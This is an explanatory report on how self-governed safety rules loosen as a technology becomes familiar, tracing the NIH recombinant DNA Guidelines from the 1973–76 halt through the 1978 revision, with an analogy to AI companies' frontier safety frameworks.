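# How self-governed safety rules loosen as a technology becomes familiar: recombinant DNA and frontier AI

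## What it means for safety rules to loosen

Scientists and companies sometimes write the safety rules for their own work, and they often relax those rules as the work becomes familiar. The best documented case comes from genetics. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds biomedical research, issued the NIH Guidelines, which were safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Much of this research then required specially equipped laboratories. Investigators also had to get NIH's approval before making any change to a project already under way, as Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

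By 1982 most recombinant DNA work needed neither a special laboratory nor prior approval. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies, reported in 1981 that scientists could do 85 percent of the experiments at the lowest levels of containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* notes that the 1982 guidelines still applied to every institution that took NIH money and still required review of certain experiments.

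The strict rules on recombinant DNA came to cover far less research in only six years. The change may have been a sensible correction of rules that were too tight, or people may simply have stopped worrying. The same uncertainty now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable systems have written their own safety rules and begun to revise them.

### The two technologies

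A recombinant DNA experiment usually starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that is separate from a bacterium's chromosome and copies itself inside the cell. Scientists take plasmids out of the bacterium and cut them open with an enzyme. They cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a human, in the same way and mix the two in a test tube. Some of the plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The scientists then put these plasmids into a living bacterium, the host, and each time the host divides, both daughter cells get a copy.

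The result is still a bacterium. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, by Talbot's account, and makes up under a thousandth of the cell's DNA. The usual host was *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. One inserted gene can still turn a bacterium into a source of human insulin. The fear in 1976 was that some other gene might make a bacterium cause disease, and that it might then escape the laboratory. The NIH Guidelines therefore set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. P1 was roughly the practice of a hospital's microbiology laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports on air-tight cabinets.

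A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan an experiment, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. A model that was at the frontier two years ago probably no longer is.

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes about frontier AI models. In it, the company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and commits to certain steps if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. As with the containment levels of 1976, the precautions increase with the suspected hazard.

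### Rules that people write for themselves

This report calls a safety rule self-governed when the people it binds write or enforce it, or when the body that funds them does. An AI company's safety framework is a clear case, because the company drafts it, applies it and can rewrite it. The NIH Guidelines are a mixed case. Scientists in the field asked for the rules, and a committee initially made up entirely of scientists drafted them, but a government agency issued them and could withhold funding from anyone who broke them.

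By contrast, a legislature passes a statute that binds everyone in the jurisdiction. Courts can punish those who break it, and only the legislature can repeal it. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, notes that NIH had no statutory power to regulate and had authority over only its own employees and the holders of its grants and contracts. Its only penalty was to suspend or end a laboratory's research funding, so it could not penalize companies that received none. Most companies said they would comply anyway.

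People at the time found this confusing. One of the questions in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* was whether the Commerce Department had "exempted" private researchers from the NIH Guidelines. The answer was that the Guidelines had no legal effect on private researchers in the first place. But Berkeley, California, and Princeton, New Jersey, made them mandatory within their borders, so the same text was law in some towns and a condition of funding in others.

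The difference that matters most for loosening is how easily a rule can change. From December 1978, anyone could propose an amendment to the NIH Guidelines. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the committee discussed it in public, and an official then decided. Talbot counted a revision about every three months. By comparison, Congress took up 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none.

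Fredrickson considered this flexibility a strength. He argued that a more rigid procedure would reduce the chance of adapting the rules in time to new information, and plenty of it was arriving. That is a good argument as long as new information drives the changes. But if the makers of a rule can easily correct it, they can also easily abandon it, and they may have an interest in doing so. As Peterson observes, critics could say that NIH had a conflict of interest, since it funded the research it was policing and presumably wanted more of it.

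### Three reasons for loosening

People relax a safety rule for one of three reasons, or for a mixture of them.

Evidence-driven loosening happens when a test or finding shows that the hazard is smaller than people assumed when they made the rule. For example, parents who suspect that their child has a nut allergy keep nuts out of the house, then allow them again when a doctor's allergy test comes back negative.

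Familiarity-driven loosening happens when people relax a safety rule because they have grown used to an activity and nothing has visibly gone wrong. A homeowner cleaning the gutters for the first time asks someone to hold the ladder. By the tenth autumn, the homeowner climbs up alone, even though the ladder is no steadier and a fall would hurt just as much.

Pressure-driven loosening happens when following a rule takes time or money, or puts an organisation at a disadvantage to its rivals. For example, a delivery firm that checks its vans' tyres every morning might switch to weekly checks after a competitor starts promising earlier deliveries.

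In a laboratory or a company, learning that a risk is small and merely getting used to it tend to happen together, which makes them harder to tell apart than in everyday life. Johnson (1982) wrote in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that after ten years of experience with recombinant DNA many people believed the early estimates of risk to be exaggerated. "Experience" could mean ten years of experiments that might have revealed a danger, or ten years in which nobody fell ill and people stopped worrying. The Office of Technology Assessment was more specific, writing that the information on risk came from experiments designed to test for hazards, experiments run for other purposes, and scientific meetings. An experiment designed to test for hazards can reveal one, and everyone involved knows what a bad result would look like. A meeting is harder to classify, because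 the people there may be weighing data or telling one another that they no longer worry.

An uneventful record is evidence of safety, though often weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose that each experiment has a probability *p* of causing an accident. The chance of getting through *n* experiments without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of 300 experiments without an accident is only about 5 percent, so after such a run it is reasonable to doubt that accidents are that common. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 97 percent, so the same run is almost no evidence against a risk of that size. Ruling out rare accidents therefore takes a much longer record than ruling out frequent ones, yet many strict rules exist to prevent accidents that are rare and severe. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact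 Statement* (1976) counted the chance of an event that could cause severe injury as an environmental impact "however low the probability".

The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice an accident and that the future will resemble the past. Neither assumption is safe when people are about to drop a rule. Talbot could point to more than ten years of work, thousands of laboratories and millions of bacterial clones carrying recombinant DNA, with no demonstrated hazard. That record deserves real weight, but scientists built up part of it under containment, and that part shows only that contained work was safe. The decision to drop the rule depends on whether the same work would be safe without containment.

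Pressure also affects which evidence people look for. Researchers who find a rule burdensome have a strong reason to run an experiment that might justify removing it, and nobody has quite the same reason to run one that might justify tightening it. The experiment may still be sound. Evidence is also the most respectable reason to give for a change, so it is likely to appear in the official explanation whether or not it led to the change.

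### Four ways a rule can loosen

"The rules loosened" can also describe quite different events. The most obvious is a change to the text that weakens a requirement for work the rules still cover. In January 1980, for example, NIH lowered the physical containment it required for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12.

A rule-maker can instead leave the requirement alone and narrow its scope. In July 1981 NIH exempted research using K-12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines. About 80 percent of all studies used K-12, according to Johnson, so this exemption loosened the rules more than any change to containment levels could have. Someone who read only the requirements for the remaining experiments would have missed it.

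Safety rules can also loosen when oversight moves closer to the people being overseen. The revision of January 1980 freed a large share of the scientists working with K-12 from sending NIH the details of their experiments. They now had to notify only their institutional biosafety committee, which was based at their own university or institute. By 1981 about 200 of these committees did nearly all the monitoring. Such a change can leave precautions at the bench intact while making it less likely that anyone outside the institution will hear about a lapse. Each committee had to include at least two members with no tie to the institution, but that is a weaker check than having a federal office read the plans.

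Finally, a rule can loosen because people ignore it, even if its text is unchanged. No one announces this kind of loosening, so it is the hardest to measure. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of rare violations at universities and judged that none had endangered health or the environment. It also found that NIH did almost nothing to monitor compliance, so the number of known violations is a poor guide to the actual number.

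A rule can even fail to affect practice from the start. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. After the programme began, an accident at one company did much less damage to the share prices of similar companies, even though the programme had not led its members to improve their performance. Investors seem to have given companies credit for the existence of the rules. This is a reason to look past the text of any self-governed rule to what people do under it, although it is not strictly a case of loosening, since the rules had little effect to begin with.

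The same four possibilities exist for an AI company. It could leave every capability threshold in its safety framework unchanged and still loosen the framework, for instance by testing fewer of its models or letting its own staff make a judgement that outsiders used to make.

### What would have kept the rule in place?

Asking what someone would have had to observe for the rule to stay helps to sort these cases, and the chapters that follow apply this test throughout.

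A positive test result would have kept the nut ban in place, and the doctor looked for one with a test that could have found it. A fall, or at least a bad wobble, would have kept the homeowner's rule in place, but nobody was looking for one, and it would have come too late to be much use as a warning. No observation about tyres would have changed the delivery firm's decision, because that decision depended on a rival's delivery times.

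In practice, it is harder to tell whether findings led rule-makers to loosen a rule, mainly because people seldom write down beforehand what would change their minds. The indirect signs include whether anyone ran a test that could have come out badly, and whether they said in advance what a bad result would be. If rule-makers relax the requirements for some experiments but keep them for others, and can point to a difference in the findings, then the findings probably mattered. If they relax all the requirements at once, it is harder to believe that the findings were the reason.

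One objection to the test is that it sets a higher standard for dropping a rule than anyone met in adopting it. The objection has some force here. The National Institutes of Health conceded in 1976 that confidence in its new rules rested essentially on the judgement of scientists, because there was so little data. If the rules began as educated guesses, it is not obvious why removing them should take experiments. The usual answer is that people can later make up some of the research time lost to an overly strict rule, but may be unable to recall an escaped organism. Delay can also harm people, though, if the research would have led to a treatment. The test therefore requires only that some possible finding would have kept the rule in place and that somebody was in a position to make it, which is less than proof of safety.

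The test also does not show whether a decision turned out well. People under pressure may drop a rule that was useless all along, or they may drop a rule on good evidence and need it again when the technology changes.

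## 1973 to 1976: scientists pause their work and write strict rules

No accident prompted the rules on recombinant DNA. The concern began with an experiment that nobody had yet done.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His group began preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli* as well. That June his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, then telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack did not want it to carry genes from a tumour virus.

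Millions of people had already received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines, and the available records showed no rise in cancer among them. This was reassuring about the virus itself but a poor guide to what the same genes might do inside a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other scientists and in the autumn of 1971 postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

He also arranged a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The participants found no evidence that any virus then known caused cancer in humans. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had pressed for precautions, recalled feeling less concerned afterwards. Many of the scientists worried instead that new safety facilities would use up research money. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for progress against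 cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

### The voluntary halt

Meanwhile the experiments were becoming much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so that any two pieces it has cut can join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences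 to study the problem. They also voted to publish their request.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- Type 1 experiments would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it.
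- Type 2 experiments would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria, such as a plasmid.

For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that scientists weigh the plans carefully.

The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay worthwhile research and might end some of it. Boyer and Cohen signed, although the halt covered the kind of work they had just pioneered. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop Type 1 experiments he already had under way.

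The letter also allowed scientists to resume the halted experiments once they had either evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and they proposed that it first oversee experiments to measure the hazards.

### Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the halt should end. On the second day Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the halt without adopting the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

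By the time of the conference, scientists had learned very little more about the hazards. In the conference's report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help or hinder them. The progress was on the other condition, preventing spread. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria and DNA carriers that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. One group stayed up that night and designed a safer carrier on paper. The halt therefore ended largely on the promise of better containment, though the conference made some of the more worrying experiments wait until the weakened organisms existed.

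Besides evidence and caution, legal concerns influenced the scientists. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning, only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' statement.

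In its most important sentence for the later history, the organisers called for protection to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as methods improved and scientists revised their assessments of the risks. Since an escaped organism may be impossible to recall, people who do not know how much protection they need should start with more than their best guess and reduce it as they learn.

So the scientists were already planning to loosen the rules while they were still writing them. The statement also allowed for tightening, but rules that are deliberately strict at the start will mostly be loosened, and the organisers expected research to show that many of the hazards were smaller than they suspected. They were fairly specific about some of the evidence that would justify loosening the rules, such as proof that a weakened host could not grow outside the laboratory. Elsewhere they referred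 only to "future experience", which could mean almost anything, including a few years without an accident.

### What the 1976 Guidelines required

The new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference, then spent most of 1975 drafting its own. Most critics who wrote in about the July draft thought the rules were too lax. Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final Guidelines on 23 June.

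Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* K-12 had to meet set levels of both physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice at P1 to sealed cabinets at P4. A P2 laboratory restricted access during hazardous work, banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and used safety cabinets for procedures that might throw droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory also kept its air pressure below that of the surrounding building so that air flowed inward.

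The biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3, as Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. EK1 meant standard K-12 with plasmids or viruses that do not spread easily. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier, for example by making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, and then show that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would keep the inserted DNA alive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

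The pair of levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The strictest pairs applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists chop up all of an organism's DNA and insert the fragments without knowing which genes they contain.

| Source of the DNA, if not known to carry disease or make a toxin | Required levels |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
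| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Requirements were stricter for DNA from species more closely related to humans. The National Institutes of Health reasoned at the time that this DNA was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people, and that its genes were more likely to make proteins that act on the human body.

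A scientist who wants to study a chicken gene through a shotgun experiment with chicken DNA must work at P3 and EK2. If the scientist first purifies the wanted piece to 99 percent and shows that it contains no harmful genes, the scientist can lower one of the two levels by a step, to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1. Alternatively, the scientist can do the shotgun experiment at P3 and EK2, pick out the bacteria that contain the wanted gene, and study that gene thoroughly. If there is good evidence that the gene is harmless, work on those bacteria can continue at P2 and EK1.

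Here the rules loosened in response to evidence, on a small scale. The Guidelines specified what the scientist had to show before containment levels could be lowered, and the levels would have stayed the same if the DNA had contained a harmful gene. But NIH had to approve each reduction after a shotgun experiment, and it expected so many technical requests that it called its procedure a trial.

The Guidelines banned work at any containment level with DNA from dangerous disease organisms or the riskier tumour viruses, and with genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. They also banned making plant diseases worse, releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, and spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally if this could make a medicine less useful. They forbade experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the DNA was known to make a harmful product,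 although the committee could grant exceptions.

### Stricter than Asilomar

The National Institutes of Health (1976) acknowledged that its rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The conference had named three kinds of experiment to defer, while NIH prohibited six. For primate DNA, the conference had asked for a laboratory roughly equivalent to P3 and a weakened host roughly equivalent to EK2. NIH required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed and P4 laboratories were scarce, so few scientists could do this work. NIH's own committee had been willing to allow the release of organisms after careful tests, but Fredrickson banned it outright.

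NIH also made the rules harder to loosen. The Asilomar organisers had written that protection should change as assessments of risk changed. By Singer's account, the Guidelines required containment to start high and be "modified only when there is substantial relevant information". That put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted less protection. According to the notes in *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the philosopher Daniel Callahan had argued at the February hearing that the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers" and not to the researchers.

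The tightening seems to have been a response to criticism and to the need for public trust, which are respectable reasons for caution. No discovery of danger explains it, and in September 1976 the National Institutes of Health knew of no case in which recombinant DNA had produced a hazardous agent. The lack of new evidence behind the stricter rules makes later changes harder to judge. A return from the 1976 levels to the Asilomar levels would look like a large relaxation, but it would only restore what most of the specialists at Asilomar had accepted sixteen months earlier.

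### Review before the work began

In their grant applications, scientists had to estimate the hazard of each experiment and describe the containment they would use. A committee at their own institution certified that the laboratory was suitable. The panels of scientists who judged NIH grant applications then checked the estimate and could refer disputes to the advisory committee.

Scientists who broke the Guidelines risked losing their funding, at first from NIH and soon from other agencies. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, among others, had applied the Guidelines to the researchers they funded. NIH also asked journals to have authors describe their containment measures when they published results. Fredrickson expected this to strongly encourage compliance, because scientists had little reason to do an experiment they could not publish.

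The central review was partly the scientists' own choice. In his history of the Guidelines, Fredrickson recalled that they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments and preferred to deal with NIH. The scientists then had to wait for NIH to review their experiments.

### Two design faults

Fredrickson later judged that the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. One fault was that the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infectious disease. He thought these experts would have better understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

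An incident at Asilomar supports Fredrickson. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked members of the plasmid working group to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little. But the committee that drafted the Guidelines knew the main facts about K-12, including that it does not usually settle in the human bowel. Its members worried that K-12 stays alive on its way through and might pass its plasmids to bacteria that do live there. Infection specialists would probably have changed how much weight the committee gave that possibility more than they would have added to its knowledge. Fredrickson also wrote after spending two years fighting to get the rules revised, so he had reason to stress their flaws.

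The other fault, which is harder to dispute, is that the Guidelines called for a review at least once a year but contained no procedure for making changes and gave NIH no discretion to make even minor ones. Fredrickson had counted on quick changes. Instead, opponents of the research focused on how NIH could lawfully amend its rules, and the text stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, until the first revision took effect in January 1979. Because NIH could not adjust the containment levels one at a time as results came in, new findings and researchers' complaints accumulated together, making it harder to tell which of them eventually led to the changes.

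## 1977 to 1978: the first loosening and the evidence for it

NIH's advisory committee began rewriting the Guidelines in January 1977, about half a year after NIH issued them. In May its members drafted a new opening paragraph that would exempt combinations of DNA from species known to exchange genes in nature. Roy Curtiss, who sat on the committee, told colleagues that most people would agree the exempted experiments carried no risk, and that the change would probably remove 75 percent of the paperwork. On 20 and 21 June, NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* K-12. The committee met again the next day to continue its draft.

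So the members had started to loosen the rules before Falmouth. They could still have changed course, because they did not present the full revision to Fredrickson until September.

### Falmouth

The workshop brought in the specialists whom the molecular biologists had largely left out in 1976. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), 45 experts in infectious diseases and microbiology attended. Sydney Brenner, who had led the session on biological containment at Asilomar, was there too, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the proceedings in 1978 as *Risk Assesment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with e. Coli K12 Workshop*. The participants reached three conclusions:

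- K-12 does not flourish in the human gut.
- Nobody had shown that the kind of plasmid the Guidelines allowed could spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.
- K-12 could not be turned into a harmful strain, even when researchers used standard genetic techniques to give it factors known to help bacteria cause disease.

The Office of Technology Assessment broke an accident into steps, which helps show how much these conclusions reduce the risk. A dangerous gene has to get into the bacterium. The bacterium has to escape, then multiply and establish itself somewhere, and then make something that causes disease. The chance of harm is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each of the four steps has a chance of 1 in 100, the chance of harm is 1 in 100 million.

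K-12 does not flourish in the gut, so an escaped bacterium is less likely to establish itself there. Attempts to make K-12 harmful failed, so the bacterium is less likely to cause disease even if it did establish itself. But both findings are about K-12. If K-12 passed its plasmid to one of the hardier bacteria that live in the gut, the foreign gene would be in a host that does flourish there, and the findings would offer little reassurance.

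Suppose that escaped K-12 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling in someone's gut and a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing its plasmid to a bacterium that already lives there. The chance that the foreign gene becomes established by either route is then about 11 in 10,000. Proof that K-12 can never settle would lower that estimate only to 10 in 10,000.

This possibility had already worried the scientists who drafted the 1976 rules, so the conclusion about plasmids mattered most. It was also the most weakly worded. The absence of any known spread is good evidence only if researchers had looked hard for it, with methods that could detect a rare transfer.

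The attempt to make K-12 harmful is more convincing, because a dangerous result would have made it hard for NIH to defend lower containment. Researchers gave the bacterium genes that they had reason to think would help it cause disease, but it did not become dangerous. A random fragment of frog DNA is much less likely to make it so. Experts on infectious disease also stressed that a microbe needs many factors working together to cause disease, so a single added piece of DNA is unlikely to produce an epidemic strain. The result is weaker evidence about bacteria that might harm people by making a toxin or a hormone, without being especially infectious. NIH kept its ban on work with genes for potent toxins.

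Much remained to be tested after the Falmouth meeting. NIH was paying researchers to measure how weakened strains survived in mice, human volunteers, simulated spills and sewage plants, and its spending on these contracts peaked in 1978 at just over half a million dollars. The meeting's conclusions also covered only one species. As late as 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that other hosts, such as yeast, might need separate assessments.

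Some of the new results were less reassuring. Curtiss had developed a weakened strain called χ1776, and one of its built-in weaknesses was sensitivity to bile salts, the natural detergents in the gut. Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson (1978), in *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776*, found that this sensitivity varied. This meant that one of the safeguards was less dependable than scientists had assumed, though not that the strain could live in people, since it had other weaknesses.

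### Viruses and natural recombination

Experiments with DNA from animal viruses needed a separate discussion. They were one of the two types that scientists had halted in 1974, and Fredrickson later believed that the 1976 rules on them needed more thought. When critics challenged some of the proposed containment levels at a public hearing in December 1977, NIH arranged further meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization held a workshop on viruses in Ascot, England, in January 1978.

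The scientists at Ascot concluded that a virus is probably less dangerous as recombinant DNA inside a bacterium than when free. A free virus can enter its host's cells, but a copy of its DNA inside K-12 would first have to get out of the bacterium intact and then reach a cell it could infect. On this reasoning, it made little sense to demand stricter precautions for a piece of a virus in a bacterium than for the virus itself, which laboratories already handled.

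The main objection was that a gut bacterium might carry viral DNA to places in the body that the free virus would never reach. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that there was no evidence that viruses could readily escape from a bacterium and go on to cause infection. That was true, but it was a weak answer in 1978, because researchers did not publish the main test, which used the tumour virus polyoma, until 1979. The Ascot conclusion was a sensible inference by people who knew viruses well, and NIH acted on it before the test results were available.

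Another argument for loosening was that similar recombination also happens in nature. In 1977 scientists circulated an unpublished report of experiments in which DNA from lower and higher forms of life recombined naturally. If such combinations have been arising for millions of years, laboratories are probably not creating wholly new kinds of organisms, as some feared. This is much weaker evidence that a particular combination is safe, since new strains of influenza also arise naturally and some cause epidemics. Laboratories can also make a rare combination on purpose and grow it in large numbers.

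People also drew reassurance from findings that pointed in opposite directions. The Office of Technology Assessment was reassured that plant and animal genes are structured differently from bacterial genes, which makes a bacterium unlikely to use them by accident. In April 1977, a geneticist who wanted NIH to relax the rules told Fredrickson that some genes from higher organisms do work in bacteria. He thought this suggested that the two groups are similar enough to have exchanged DNA throughout their history. These observations may both be correct, since some genes could work in bacteria even if most do not. But if people treat either finding as a reason to relax the rules, it is hard to see what finding would have persuaded them to keep the rules in place.

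### Curtiss and Berg change their minds

Curtiss had been one of the more cautious scientists in 1974. In 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson about his risk experiments with *E. coli* and concluded that K-12, with its approved DNA carriers, posed no danger to humans. He then called on NIH to ease its containment requirements. He had an interest in the outcome, since the rules restricted his own field. But his experiments could have shown K-12 to be more dangerous than expected, and his reversal is probably the clearest case in these two years of evidence changing someone's mind.

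Berg's case is more mixed. In March 1977 the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked him whether he regretted raising the alarm. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts that Berg tried to avoid the question, then replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." By 17 October he was writing to oppose a House bill to regulate the research, saying his assessment of the risks had changed. He cited more than three years of experience, the safer strains now available, and virtually unanimous agreement among infection experts that K-12 could not become a disease organism or even live in humans.

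This was a little stronger than what the Falmouth experts had concluded. They had found that K-12 does not flourish in the gut, which is a weaker claim than that it cannot live there. On plasmids, they had concluded only that nobody had shown them to spread. Berg also stressed that the hazards were still speculative. He and the other signers of the 1974 letter had admitted this at the time but had asked for a halt anyway.

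A later draft statement, written in the name of the 1974 signers, called their earlier fears exaggerated and unwarranted. It cited more than 250 investigations with no indication of harm. That record is decent evidence against frequent accidents but little evidence against rare ones.

Berg's letter and the draft statement were both arguments against legislation, and that was a large part of the reason for writing them.

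### Congress, the courts and the laboratories

In February 1977 Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas introduced a bill to regulate recombinant DNA research, and Representative Richard Ottinger of New York introduced a companion bill in the House. Fredrickson counted 12 bills in the 1977–78 Congress, though other counts are higher. Some would have required licences for researchers and laboratories, and one proposal would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risks, as Johnson records. On 23 February NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed laws, including some that set heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalled that the scientists had been rather indifferent until then.

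The government also wanted a law, mainly to cover the companies that NIH could not bind. A committee of federal agencies concluded in March that existing laws would not cover all the research, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill on 1 April. He later rewrote it radically, and many scientists thought parts of it were far too restrictive.

The scientists' case against a law changed during 1977. In a January letter to Ottinger, Singer (1977) argued that a law was unnecessary because the NIH Guidelines gave confidence that dangerous organisms would not escape. By autumn, Berg was arguing that a law was unnecessary because the danger itself was so doubtful. Singer's argument supports keeping the Guidelines strict, while Berg's supports relaxing them. The Falmouth meeting took place between the two, so the change may have been an honest response to evidence, but the scientists'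 conclusion about legislation stayed the same.

Scientists lobbied hard, and as soon as they could get reports that made the research look less hazardous, sometimes in draft, they circulated them. In a letter apparently from these years, Fredrickson complained of a "hurricane of political action", praised a correspondent for writing to Senator Alan Cranston and urged the correspondent to do more. Two major bills passed committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the loss of momentum to the lobbying, the growing belief that the risks were small, and the wider role and membership of NIH's advisory committee. In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators acknowledged that a law was unlikely and asked Joseph Califano, whose Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) included NIH, to close the gaps using his existing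 powers.

In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. A second suit, *Mack v. Califano*, sought to block NIH's polyoma study, which tested whether the research was dangerous. Blocking the study would have left both sides with less evidence about the danger. In March 1978 the court refused to stop it, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences of the experiments.

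Meanwhile, local hearings in Ann Arbor, San Diego, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, raised the prospect that rules would differ from town to town. The text of the Guidelines was still frozen, and researchers were particularly irritated that they needed NIH's approval to change their projects.

Companies also complained. A trade article in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) said drug researchers wanted to work with *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that make many antibiotics. The rules required P4 laboratories, which the companies did not have, and proof of safety that would take much more development work. The Office of Technology Assessment said the ban on copying hepatitis B virus genes gave two European groups a head start of about a year, but warned that there was little information on such disadvantages.

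The lobbying is a reason to wonder whether an unfavourable result would have circulated as quickly as the Falmouth findings did, but it doesn't make those findings wrong. Infection specialists presumably had less to gain from looser rules than molecular biologists did.

### The December 1978 revision

NIH published the committee's proposal in September 1977, and it became policy fifteen months later. HEW released a new version in July 1978, gave the public 60 days to comment, and held a hearing on 15 September under Peter Libassi, the department's general counsel. Officials reviewed 170 letters and met separately with environmentalists, drug companies and members of the institutional biosafety committees. NIH issued the final text in December, and it took effect on 2 January 1979.

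The new Guidelines exempted several kinds of experiment that officials now judged harmless and lowered containment for almost all the rest. The archive note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli* describes the requirements for the K-12 strain as greatly eased. The Guidelines also let NIH make exceptions to its bans case by case.

Oversight also moved closer to the laboratories. Institutional biosafety committees now approved most experiments, which no longer needed NIH review before they started. NIH still kept a register of projects and checked the committees' decisions. Local approval saved a lot of time, but central review had sometimes been useful. Scientists once applied to NIH's advisory committee without mentioning that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. The committee rejected the application only because one member happened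 to know the species. A local committee of five or six people is less likely to include someone with that knowledge.

In exchange, critics got more openness. Fredrickson described them as exacting "a more generous tax in procedure". This revision introduced the 30 days' notice and public discussion of proposed changes. At least a fifth of each institutional biosafety committee had to come from outside the institution, and most of its records had to be open. Califano took over appointing the national committee's members and added 14 people, six of whom were not biologists, as Johnson notes. The enlarged committee of 25 had to include at least six experts in fields such as law, public policy and the environment. Its charter still called it a technical committee, although Califano said he wanted people to be able to raise ethical issues there.

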